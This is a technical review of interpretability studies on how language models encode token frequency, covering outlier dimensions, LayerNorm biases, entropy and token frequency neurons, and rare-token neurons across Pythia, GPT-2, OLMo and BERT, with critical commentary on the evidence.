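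In OLMo models, the share of edits that succeeded correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times that a relation's subjects and answers occurred in the same training sequence. It correlated less strongly with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the answers alone (0.59). On average, more than 90% of edits succeeded once subjects and answers had occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Larger models may therefore need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this.

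Merullo and colleagues tested eight OLMo checkpoints, from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens, and found that the thresholds held throughout training. A thousand joint occurrences are a share of the text about 50 times larger at the first checkpoint than at the last, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than the share.

A model can also complete a relation correctly without representing it linearly. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly in 84% of cases, but only 44% of edits succeeded. The stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. For eight commonsense relations, such as the outside colour of a fruit, the correlation with co-occurrence was weaker, at 0.42, possibly because texts often express these relations without naming both terms.

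Merullo and colleagues used measures of how linear a relation was to predict how often its answers appeared in the training text, and about 70% of the predictions were within a factor of ten. Predictions from the model's accuracy and answer probabilities alone were much worse. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that co-occurrence makes relations linear. Common relations may also appear in more uniform sentences, and testing the cause would require retraining models with different co-occurrence counts.

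## Dimensions and neurons that favour frequent tokens

A language model with no information about the context would do best by predicting the unigram distribution. Softmax produces this distribution if each token's logit equals the logarithm of its frequency, plus the same constant for every token. Under the idealised Zipf law, the logit of the most frequent token would have to be 9.2 higher than that of the 10,000th. GPT-2, Pythia and many later models don't add a learned bias to each token's logit, so this difference has to come from the final hidden state and the output vectors. Researchers have traced part of it to a few dimensions of the final hidden state, a bias in the last normalisation step and certain neurons in the last MLP.

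### Outlier dimensions

*Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) covers eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and recorded the final hidden state, which the model multiplies by the output embedding. They counted an activation as extreme if its absolute value was among the largest 1% across all dimensions and passages. An outlier dimension is one whose median activation is extreme, so its activation is extreme for at least half of the passages. At most 2% of dimensions can meet this definition. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of a total of 3,584 to 5,120.

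The researchers then set these dimensions to zero. The table gives the share of passages for which the model's most probable token was correct, and the number of different tokens it predicted, before and after this change. The last column shows whether the model has tied embeddings.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Distinct predicted tokens | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 | No |
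| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% → 41.9% | 6,334 → 7,098 | No |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% → 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 | No |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% → 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 | No |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 | No |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% → 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 | Yes |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 | Yes |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 | No |

In Pythia-12B, removing the outlier dimensions, 0.7% of the total, lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and made the predictions much more varied. Removing the same number of random dimensions changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Random dimensions mostly have small values, so this control does not rule out that removing any equally large part of the hidden state would do as much harm. But the OPT-13B result suggests that large values alone are not enough to make a dimension important.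 That model's outlier dimensions are the most extreme of all, at 29 standard deviations above the mean, yet removing them had little effect.

Macocco and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only the outlier dimensions. Pythia-12B then predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages and "a" for 5,015. Its accuracy was 4.7%, compared with less than 0.1% when they kept the same number of random dimensions. With only its outlier dimensions, Llama-3-8B mostly predicted "in", commas, opening brackets and "and".

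The effect extends beyond the most common words. On logarithmic scales, the number of times Pythia-12B predicted a token rose with the token's frequency at a slope of 1.35. Without the outlier dimensions, the slope fell to 0.74. A slope above 1 means the model predicted common tokens more often than they occur. Its probabilities could still be accurate, because these counts include only the most probable token at each position. A model that correctly gives "the" a probability of 30% and divides the rest among many nouns will predict "the" every time.

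### A near-constant bonus

A logit is a sum over dimensions, so it splits into two parts. If $c$ is the final hidden state, $e_t$ the output vector of token $t$ and $O$ the set of outlier dimensions, then

$$z_t = \sum_{i\in O} c_i\,e_{t,i} + \sum_{i\notin O} c_i\,e_{t,i}.$$

Macocco and colleagues considered two ways a model could still predict rarer tokens. The outlier dimensions might favour "the" only in contexts where it fits, or they might favour it everywhere, with the other dimensions outweighing them when a rarer token fits. To find out which, the researchers picked tokens that each model predicted equally often with and without its outlier dimensions, such as "States" for Pythia-12B.

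The outlier dimensions added about 5 to the logit of "the" even where Pythia-12B predicted "States", which is about as much as they added where it predicted a common token. A bonus of 5 multiplies a token's odds against another token by about 148. The model predicted "States" only because the other 5,084 dimensions favoured it over "the" by more than that bonus. The same pattern held for other tokens and in four more models. In OLMo-2-13B, the outlier dimensions lowered all the logits but lowered those of common tokens least, which has the same effect after softmax.

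These dimensions therefore act much like the missing constant for each token. If $c_i$ hardly changes between positions, the first sum depends only on the token's output vector, so frequency has to appear in the matching coordinates of the output embedding. In many cases it does. The coordinates of output vectors in outlier dimensions tended to correlate more strongly with token frequency, positively or negatively, than those in other dimensions. Some ordinary dimensions also had high correlations, so the output embedding does not store frequency only in the outlier dimensions.

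A constant bonus also affects the geometry of hidden states. Suppose that 36 of 5,120 dimensions had the same values at every position, ten times the typical size of the others, and that the rest varied at random around zero. The average cosine similarity between hidden states would be 0.41, even though the other 99.3% of dimensions added nothing to it on average. A mechanism for predicting frequent tokens can therefore make final hidden states anisotropic. It is unlikely to explain the anisotropy of the middle layers, where Razzhigaev and colleagues found the highest values in decoders, because most of these dimensions become outliers only near the end of the model.

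### Sources and onset

Macocco and colleagues looked for parameters that could produce such large and steady values in the matrix of neuron output vectors in the last MLP. They calculated the matrix's singular vectors, the perpendicular directions in which it can change the hidden state. Starting with the strongest, they marked every coordinate more than three standard deviations from the mean. In Pythia-12B, 25 of the 43 marked coordinates in the second singular vector were outlier dimensions, compared with about 0.3 expected by chance. In the final normalisation step, 16 of 52 unusual weights and 20 of 39 unusual biases also belonged to outlier dimensions.

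The likely sources of the outliers differ between models. In Llama-3-8B and OPT-13B, only the MLP matrix seemed to contribute, while in StableLM-12B the normalisation weights stood out. The researchers did not change any of these parameters, so the overlaps suggest where the outliers come from but do not prove it.

Pythia's checkpoints show when the outlier dimensions appear. The table compares the accuracy of Pythia-12B before and after their removal.

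| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Of these, still outliers at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% → 11.4% |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% → 26.5% |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6% → 29.4% |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% → 30.7% |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% → 34.3% |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% → 35.7% |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% → 34.3% |

Most of the increase comes between steps 2,000 and 4,000, and the model's reliance on these dimensions keeps growing long afterwards. But at step 500, the model had only one outlier dimension and already predicted words such as "the", "that" and "and" too often, so outlier dimensions cannot be how Pythia first learns token frequency. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the model later concentrates this task in a few dimensions so that the others can respond to context. The set of outlier dimensions also changes during training, and 27 of the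 38 at step 4,000 were no longer outliers at the end.

### Three models that deviate

OPT-13B, Gemma-9B and StableLM-12B all have outlier dimensions, but these do not clearly favour frequent tokens. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, their contributions to the logits of the tokens they favour sum to almost zero. With only its outlier dimensions, OPT-13B predicted the single token "I" for 46,181 of 50,000 passages. StableLM-12B depends heavily on its outlier dimensions, but without them it predicted fewer distinct tokens and predicted common tokens even more often.

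Macocco and colleagues do not identify the reason. In their list of model settings, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B are the only two of the eight models with tied embeddings, which may be part of the explanation. A tied model that stored frequency in a few coordinates of its output vectors would also feed those coordinates into its first layer, which might make storing frequency this way less useful. Two models are too few to establish this, and Gemma-9B, unlike the others, also learned partly from another model's outputs. StableLM-12B has untied embeddings, so tying cannot explain all three cases.

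### Frequency in output biases

Older models had already shown that a fixed part of the last step can carry token frequency. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied the bias in the final layer normalisation (LayerNorm) of BERT and GPT-2. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $m$ of the hidden state $h$, divides by its standard deviation $s$, multiplies each dimension by a learned weight in $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $b$. In GPT-2, the logit of token $t$ is therefore

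$$z_t = \frac{1}{s}\,e_t\cdot\big(\gamma\odot(h-m)\big) + e_t\cdot b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The last term is the same in every context. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the four GPT-2 models, it had a rank correlation of 0.78 with token frequency.

Removing $b$ made common words less probable and rare words more probable. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a model's average prediction and the word frequencies in its training text. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match.

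| Model | With the bias | Without the bias |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| BERT-large | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

All four GPT-2 models match the training frequencies equally well, but the larger ones depend much less on this bias, so they must encode most of the frequency information elsewhere. The same difference appeared when the models generated text. Removing the bias raised the perplexity of GPT-2 Small from 19.4 to 65.9, but that of GPT-2 XL only from 11.4 to 12.1. Halving the bias in GPT-2 Large made its text more varied and raised its perplexity by 0.2 points.

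Kobayashi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Small further on abstracts of machine learning papers. The bias term's correlation with word frequencies rose from 0.38 to 0.62 for the abstracts and fell from 0.78 to 0.73 for the original training text. The stored frequencies can therefore adapt to new text, although abstracts differ from web pages in more than word frequency.

The direction of $b$ also contributes to the common component of token vectors. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed this direction from BERT-base's output vectors, the vectors' average cosine similarity fell from 0.15 to 0.09. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* reports that in GPT-2, tokens with longer output vectors, many of which are rare, tend to have more negative products with $b$.

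Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen-14B and Gemma-9B have no bias in their final normalisation step, but a dimension that stays large at every position could serve the same purpose. Pythia-12B has this bias, and about half of its unusual bias values lie in outlier dimensions. The bias described by Kobayashi and colleagues and the outlier dimensions described by Macocco and colleagues are therefore probably partly the same mechanism in that model.

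Frequency can occupy more than one direction. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) examines the singular directions of the output embedding in models from the Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Llama-3.1 families. The strongest and weakest directions affected the logits of frequent tokens most. Linear regression can also recover log frequency from token vectors in many open models, but a good fit does not show that a model uses the fitted direction for prediction.

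### The opposite result in BERT

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues found that BERT predicted frequent tokens more often after they disabled its outlier dimensions. RoBERTa, a closely related model, behaved similarly.

Their definition differs from that of Macocco and colleagues. They looked for dimensions with unusually large LayerNorm weights and biases across the layers, and kept only those whose removal strongly reduced accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT-base had two. The researchers set the LayerNorm weights and biases of both dimensions to zero in all 12 layers. This changed only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters but lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%.

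Disabling the outlier dimensions in this way disrupts the processing of context long before the final prediction. In an example from the tenth layer, attention no longer concentrated on separators and punctuation. A model with less information about the context will tend to predict frequent tokens. BERT can still do so because its prediction head has another LayerNorm with its own bias, the one that Kobayashi and colleagues studied. Macocco and colleagues removed dimensions only after the last layer, when the model had already processed the context, and this removed the frequency bonus itself.

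The studies also relate the dimensions to different tokens. In BERT, the values in the outlier dimensions correlated with the frequency of the token the model was reading, and for one of the two dimensions the correlation was strongest in the middle layers. Macocco and colleagues looked at the token the model was about to predict. BERT also uses the text on both sides of a word, while the eight newer models use only the text before it. These differences could explain the opposite results, but nobody appears to have applied both definitions to the same model.

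Puccetti and colleagues went further than most studies by changing token frequencies during training. They trained three medium-sized BERT models from the same initial parameters, each on a different version of the training text. The first version had a separator token after every sentence, and the second had about a tenth as many separators. The third kept all the separators but had random rare tokens in place of many occurrences of common ones.

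| Training text | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy without its most damaging outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common tokens partly replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

With more even frequencies, the model lost only 2.4 points instead of 12.7. This is evidence that uneven frequencies contribute to harmful outlier dimensions. But random replacements also damage the text, and the model was worse even before the removal. The result with fewer separators is harder to explain by frequency alone, because making this very frequent token rarer made the remaining outlier more important. Each condition had only one training run.

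An image transformer in the same study also had outlier dimensions. Removing two of them lowered its accuracy at classifying images into 100 categories from 92.5% to 84.9%. Some kinds of outlier dimension can therefore arise without uneven word frequencies.

### Token frequency neurons

Neurons can change the frequency bonus from one context to the next. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, starts from the idea that the unigram distribution is a sensible guess when the context gives little information. In Pythia-410M, the more uncertain a prediction was, the closer it tended to be to the unigram distribution. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy and distance by the KL divergence

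$$D = \sum_t f_t \ln\frac{f_t}{p_t},$$

where $f_t$ is a token's frequency and $p_t$ its predicted probability. Part of this relationship follows from the definitions. A very confident prediction leaves almost no probability for most of the vocabulary, so it must be far from the unigram distribution. Uncertainty alone would not bring the two together, though. A uniform distribution has the highest possible entropy, but in the idealised vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it is still 3.3 nats away from the unigram distribution.

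To find neurons that control this distance, Stolfo and colleagues defined a frequency direction. It has one coordinate for each token in the vocabulary:

$$v_t = \ln f_t - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{s=1}^{V}\ln f_s .$$

This is a direction in the space of logits, not hidden states. For three tokens with frequencies of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the direction is (2.27, −0.04, −2.23). If all logits start at zero, adding this vector changes the uniform distribution to exactly the unigram distribution. Adding half of it gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07.

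The researchers replaced the activation of each neuron in the last MLP with its average and measured the absolute change in loss. They then repeated the calculation but restored the logits' original component along $v$. If $\ell$ contains the original logits and $\ell'$ those after ablation, the restored logits are

$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell' + \frac{(\ell-\ell')\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v .$$

In the three-token example, suppose ablating a neuron lowers the first logit by 1 and raises the third by 1. This change lies almost exactly along $v$, so the restoration would undo nearly all of it. The restoration would change little for a neuron that mostly favours one word. The frequency-mediated effect is 1 minus the ratio of the average loss change with restoration to the average loss change without it.

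Neurons with a large frequency-mediated effect are token frequency neurons. Stolfo and colleagues found them in three models:

- In Pythia-410M, restoring the frequency component clearly reduced the effects of five selected neurons. Ablating token frequency neurons changed the distance from the unigram distribution about as much as ablating some of the entropy neurons described below.
- In Pythia-1B, the frequency-mediated effect reached about 0.6, and the change in distance was again comparable to that of entropy neurons.
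- In GPT-2 Small, the frequency-mediated effect also reached about 0.6, but entropy neurons changed the distance much more. The researchers had to estimate GPT-2's token frequencies from a similar collection of web text.

An effect of 0.6 does not mean that 60% of a neuron's output lies along the frequency direction. Some neurons had negative values because their effect on the loss grew when the researchers restored the frequency component. For those neurons, the frequency component had partly cancelled the other changes to the logits.

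The name can also mislead, because one of the clearest examples, neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M, lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Yet higher activation brings the model's predictions closer to the unigram distribution. Stolfo and colleagues infer that Pythia on average gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies, so moving towards the unigram distribution requires suppressing them. Kar's analysis of Adam also predicts that common tokens get too much probability, but only by a small amount with batches as large as Pythia's.

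The same neuron can make predictions more or less confident. On ordinary text, it increased entropy where the model's top prediction was correct. When the researchers repeated a passage of 100 tokens, its activation rose, and holding the activation down increased entropy, so the neuron was making predictions more confident there. The difference may arise because a fixed push against common tokens flattens the distribution when a common token is most likely and sharpens it when a rare one is. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to look for rare-token neurons, but without the frequency direction.

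### Entropy neurons and rescaling

Entropy neurons change a model's confidence without favouring particular tokens. They have long output vectors, but these lie mostly in directions that the output embedding maps to almost zero. In GPT-2 Small, the singular values of the output embedding drop close to zero at about the 755th of 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into the few directions from there on.

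Writing into these directions has little direct effect on the logits, but it makes the hidden state longer, so LayerNorm divides by a larger $s$ and shrinks the context-dependent part of every logit. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. Halving both logits reduces it to 0.73 but does not change their order.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by ablating neurons while holding $s$ fixed. For the entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, the change in $s$ explained about 80% of the effect on the loss. In the Pythia models and Gemma-2B it explained only 30% to 40%. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, fixing $s$ made no significant difference.

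Entropy neurons seem most active when a model might become overconfident. On repeated passages, keeping the activation of one neuron in GPT-2 Small low reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. This neuron slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but prevents very large losses on confident mistakes.

These neurons can also affect how closely predictions follow token frequency. In GPT-2, increasing $s$ shrinks the first term of the logit formula but leaves $e_t\cdot b$ unchanged. Predictions therefore move towards the distribution stored in the bias, which tracks token frequency. This may be why entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small affected the distance from the unigram distribution more than token frequency neurons did. LLaMA2-7B has no such bias, so shrinking its logits only makes its predictions more uniform.

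Later work supports the role of LayerNorm. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, gradually replaced the changing $s$ in GPT-2 with a fixed number while training the models further. After this change, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium no longer affected the loss. The average entropy of the model's predictions also fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Further training without the replacement also weakened the neurons' effect but did not remove it.

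In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), ablating entropy neurons made Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B more likely to answer from the text in their prompt and less likely to answer from what they had learned in training. The effect was larger than that of ablating most random sets of neurons. This fits the finding that entropy neurons reduce confidence during copying, but it shows that they can also change which answer a model gives. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports largely the same entropy neurons before and after models learned to follow instructions, so a different set of neurons does not explain the change in confidence. That comparison used only the neurons' weights, so their activations could still have changed.

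Some outlier dimensions may work through the same rescaling. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies dimensions that are large at nearly every position before normalisation. Its models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the square root of its average squared coordinate. This leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 10) into about (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 2), so one large value shrinks all the others. RMSNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, and a small weight on the large dimension can remove most of that dimension's contribution. In one model, that weight was as low as 0.004, while most others stayed near 1.

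Qiu and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a learned gate that could rescale the normalised values directly. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss fell slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951. The model apparently no longer needed such large values once it had another way to rescale. These dimensions contribute little to the logits, whereas the outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B are large after normalisation and add directly to the logits of common tokens. Although both kinds have extreme values at most positions, evidence about one should not count as evidence about the other.

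### One mechanism or two

Outlier dimensions and token frequency neurons both appear at the end of the model and both change how strongly predictions follow token frequency. The neurons could produce their effect by writing to the outlier dimensions. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and output vector $v_i$, it contributes approximately

$$\frac{a_i}{s}\sum_{j\in O}\gamma_j\,v_{i,j}\,e_{t,j} + \frac{a_i}{s}\sum_{j\notin O}\gamma_j\,v_{i,j}\,e_{t,j}$$

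to the logit of token $t$, apart from its effect on $s$ and on the mean that LayerNorm subtracts. If the two findings describe one mechanism, most of the neuron's effect along the frequency direction should come from the first sum.

The overlap between outlier dimensions and the strongest directions of the last MLP makes this plausible, but those directions combine the output vectors of thousands of neurons. No published study appears to have calculated the split for token frequency neurons, and Macocco and colleagues name the comparison as future work. There also seems to be no direct replication of the token frequency neurons. Macocco and colleagues examined Pythia-12B, while Stolfo and colleagues examined Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

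Their ablations also remove different things. Setting an outlier dimension to zero removes both its constant value and its variation between contexts, while replacing a neuron's activation with its average removes only the variation. A neuron that boosted common tokens by the same large amount at every position would therefore show no effect in Stolfo and colleagues' test, even if it produced the outlier dimensions.

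The two mechanisms could therefore complement each other. Outlier dimensions would supply a steady preference for common tokens, and neurons would strengthen or weaken that preference in particular contexts. Neuron 417 is consistent with this because it works against common tokens. Ablating the neurons' output separately inside and outside the outlier dimensions of one model could test the hypothesis.

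## Neurons with the most influence on rare tokens

Stolfo and colleagues identified token frequency neurons by how they shift the whole predicted distribution. Liu, Wang and Li instead looked for the neurons that matter most when the correct next token is rare, in *Emergent Specialization* (May 2025) and *Distributed Specialization* (September 2025). In both studies, about 1% of the neurons in the last MLP had an unusually large effect on rare tokens. Liu and colleagues call these rare-token neurons and conclude that they work as a coordinated group without forming a separate module. The evidence for coordination is much weaker than the ablation evidence that some neurons have large effects on rare tokens.

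### Ablating one neuron at a time

In both studies, the researchers replaced the activation $a_i$ of one last-layer neuron with its average $\bar a_i$, left everything else alone and measured the neuron's influence

$$E_i = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{n\in R}\Big|\,L\big(h_n+(\bar a_i-a_{i,n})\,v_i\big)-L(h_n)\Big|.$$

Here $R$ is the set of positions where the correct next token is rare, $h_n$ is the hidden state after the last layer, $v_i$ is the neuron's output vector and $L$ is the loss. Because the changes are absolute values, a neuron can rank high without helping the model predict rare tokens.

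The positions came from a sample of 25,088 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text. The definition of "rare" changed between the studies. In May, Liu and colleagues used tokens below the 50th percentile of frequency and kept only correctly spelled English words. In September, they lowered the cut-off to the 15th percentile and counted all tokens above it as common. They also removed the rarest tokens, below an "elbow" where the frequency curve bends sharply, because these behaved inconsistently. They report that the main patterns held at several cut-offs.

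If the percentiles count distinct tokens, the two definitions cover different text. In the idealised Zipf vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 77% of the occurrences below the 50th percentile would be common by the September definition. The rare sets could also be small, since an ordinary sample of 25,088 tokens would contain about 1,500 occurrences below the 50th percentile and 360 below the 15th, before the other filters are applied. With so few positions, some neurons may rank at the top partly by chance. Ranking the neurons on one half of the sample and measuring their influence on the other half would show how often this happens.

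### The three-part influence curve

Liu and colleagues sorted the neurons by influence and plotted influence against rank, both on logarithmic scales. The curve had three parts:

- The middle followed a power law, which is a straight line on these scales: $\log E(r) \approx \beta-\kappa\log r$ for the neuron of rank $r$.
- The most influential neurons lay above this line. This is the plateau, and its members are the rare-token neurons.
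- The least influential neurons fell far below the line, in a rapid decay.

In Pythia-410M, the plateau contained 1.7% of the 4,096 neurons, or about 70. Another 10.9% followed the power law, and 87.4% were in the rapid-decay region. The September study of six GPT-2 and Pythia models found that the plateau contained around 1% of neurons.

The word "plateau" suggests that the top neurons all have about the same influence, but a flat top would lie below a falling line extended to the left. What Liu and colleagues measured is the distance above that line:

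$$\delta(r)=\log E(r)-(\beta-\kappa\log r).$$

The top neurons followed roughly the same slope as the middle ones, at a higher level.

Common tokens showed no plateau. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025), a shorter paper on GPT-2 XL and Pythia, gives figures for common and rare tokens, divided at the 50th percentile. For common tokens, $\kappa$ was 1.84, so the tenth neuron would have about one sixty-ninth of the influence of the first, and the deviation $\delta$ was less than 0.1 for 95% of neurons. For rare tokens, $\delta$ was above 0.5 for the top 15 to 20 neurons, or at least 65% more influence than the line predicts if the logarithms are natural. This plateau is smaller than those in the other two studies, since 20 neurons are only 0.3% of the last MLP in GPT-2 XL.

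The rapid decay is less informative. A logarithmic rank axis compresses thousands of weak neurons into a narrow strip, so many ordinary distributions bend sharply downwards there. If 4,096 neurons had influences spread evenly between 0 and 1, the curve would stay almost flat for the first few hundred and then drop steeply. The May study compares the start of the decay to a phase transition in physics, but the bend alone does not support that comparison.

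The influence curve for common tokens has no plateau, but this doesn't establish that the plateau neurons are specialised for rare tokens. Liu writes that these neurons are largely inactive on common tokens, but reports influence curves rather than activations for each kind of token. The same neurons could also rank near the top for common tokens without forming a plateau. A more direct test would compare each neuron's influence on rare tokens with its influence on common ones.

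The plateau develops during training. At early checkpoints, the power law also fitted the most influential neurons. Later, about the top four rose above it, and late in training about the top 20 did. Models are still learning rare tokens during this period. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that they learn low-frequency tokens substantially later than frequent ones. But many other things change during training, including Pythia-12B's growing reliance on its outlier dimensions, so the timing does not show that learning rare tokens creates the plateau.

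### Effective dimension

Liu and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation in many contexts to test whether rare-token neurons act together. This gives one vector per neuron, with one coordinate per context. The geometry of these vectors is different from that of token vectors or hidden states, so the results provide little evidence about anisotropy in either.

If a group's activations rise and fall together, a few directions should capture most of their variation. Let $\lambda_1\geq\lambda_2\geq\dots\geq\lambda_N$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of $N$ neurons, which give the variance along each of $N$ perpendicular directions. The effective dimension is the smallest number of directions $d$ that together hold 95% of the variance:

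$$\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_d\;\geq\;0.95\,(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_N).$$

A hundred independent neurons with equal variance have an effective dimension of 95, so the ratio of effective dimension to group size is 0.95. If the neurons instead form 50 pairs, with identical activations within each pair, the ratio falls to 0.48. The table gives this ratio for five models from the September study, along with modularity, a measure of clustering.

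| Model | Dimension ratio, rare-token neurons | Dimension ratio, random neurons | Modularity, rare-token neurons | Modularity, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The rare-token neurons had a lower ratio in every model. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of coordination, but unequal variances could produce the same result. For 100 independent neurons, half of them with ten times the variance of the rest, the ratio is 0.73, which is close to the values for the larger Pythia models. Neurons with strongly varying activations also tend to score high on influence, because mean ablation changes their output more. Giving every neuron the same variance before calculating the ratio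 would remove this problem.

The May study measured similarity between pairs of neurons using cosine similarity and correlation, with very different results. The average cosine similarity was 0.41 within the groups of rare-token neurons and 0.03 among random neurons. The appendix gives correlations separately for neurons that boost rare tokens and neurons that suppress them. The average correlations within these two groups were only 0.004 to 0.052, compared with −0.007 to 0.017 for random neurons. In GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large, neurons within each group were either barely more correlated than random neurons or less correlated.

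High cosine similarity is compatible with an average correlation near zero because correlation subtracts each neuron's average activation and cosine similarity does not. Two independent neurons with an average activation of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.2 have a correlation of zero and a cosine similarity of 0.41. The high cosines may therefore only show that rare-token neurons have average activations well away from zero. An average correlation near zero could also result from strong positive and negative correlations cancelling out, which effective dimension would detect. The study also describes rare-token neurons as avoiding co-activation with other neurons, but those correlations were between −0.004 and 0.006, which is effectively zero.

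### Clusters of neurons

Liu and colleagues describe the rare-token neurons as "spatially distributed" based on a test of whether they form clusters in a network where the strength of each connection depends on how closely two neurons' activations are related. The phrase doesn't refer to positions in the MLP, which have no meaning because swapping two neurons along with all their weights changes their index numbers but not the model.

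Modularity measures this. For connection strengths $A_{ij}$, it is

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{ij}\left[A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i,c_j),$$

where $k_i$ is the total strength of neuron $i$'s connections, $m$ is the total strength in the network, and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if both neurons are in the same cluster and 0 otherwise. It compares the connections inside clusters with the number expected by chance. Four neurons that form two separate pairs have a modularity of 0.5. If all four are equally connected, no division into clusters scores above zero.

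In the September study, modularity was 1.5 to 2.5 times as high for rare-token neurons as for random neurons in all five models. But Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons are not clustered, because the difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-2.8B. A non-significant difference is weak evidence that no difference exists, especially when all five differences are in the same direction. The significance results are hard to interpret, since the two smaller Pythia models had larger differences than Pythia-2.8B, yet theirs were not significant. Liu and colleagues report no spread for these values. They also attribute the first two pairs of figures to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M in the text, but to the models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters in the table.

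*No Clustering, No Routing* provides better evidence against clusters. In Pythia-410M, modularity was 0.05 for boosting neurons and 0.03 for suppressing neurons, compared with 0.04 for random groups. In GPT-2 XL, the values were 0.11, 0.07 and 0.09, respectively. None of the differences were significant, and a second clustering method gave similar results.

The two studies report different results for GPT-2 XL, probably because their networks were built differently. The September study connected neurons by mutual information, which detects any statistical relationship between two activations. Liu's shorter paper used correlation, which detects only linear relationships, and dropped every connection weaker than 0.1. The average correlations in the May study were all below that cut-off, so few connections may have remained. A group of 15 to 20 neurons would then show little clustering whether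 or not its members were related. A conference abstract by Liu and colleagues combines the results but gives only correlation-based figures, which make the case against clusters look stronger than the full set of measurements does.

### Attention routing

A separate module might also have its own attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, to bring it information about rare tokens. Liu and colleagues compared attention for rare and common tokens and found similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.89. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the attention was. The coefficient is 0 when every position gets equal weight and approaches 1 when one position gets it all. It averaged 0.34 for rare tokens and 0.32 for common ones, not a significant difference. The September study and *No Clustering, No Routing* report the same figures, although they list different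 models, so they should count as one result.

The researchers then removed attention heads and measured the change in the rare-token neurons' activations. Liu reports that in Pythia-410M, the activations fell by 7.8% after removing the head with the greatest effect, 7.1% after removing a random head, and 42.1% after removing all the heads in a layer. The results for GPT-2 XL were nearly the same.

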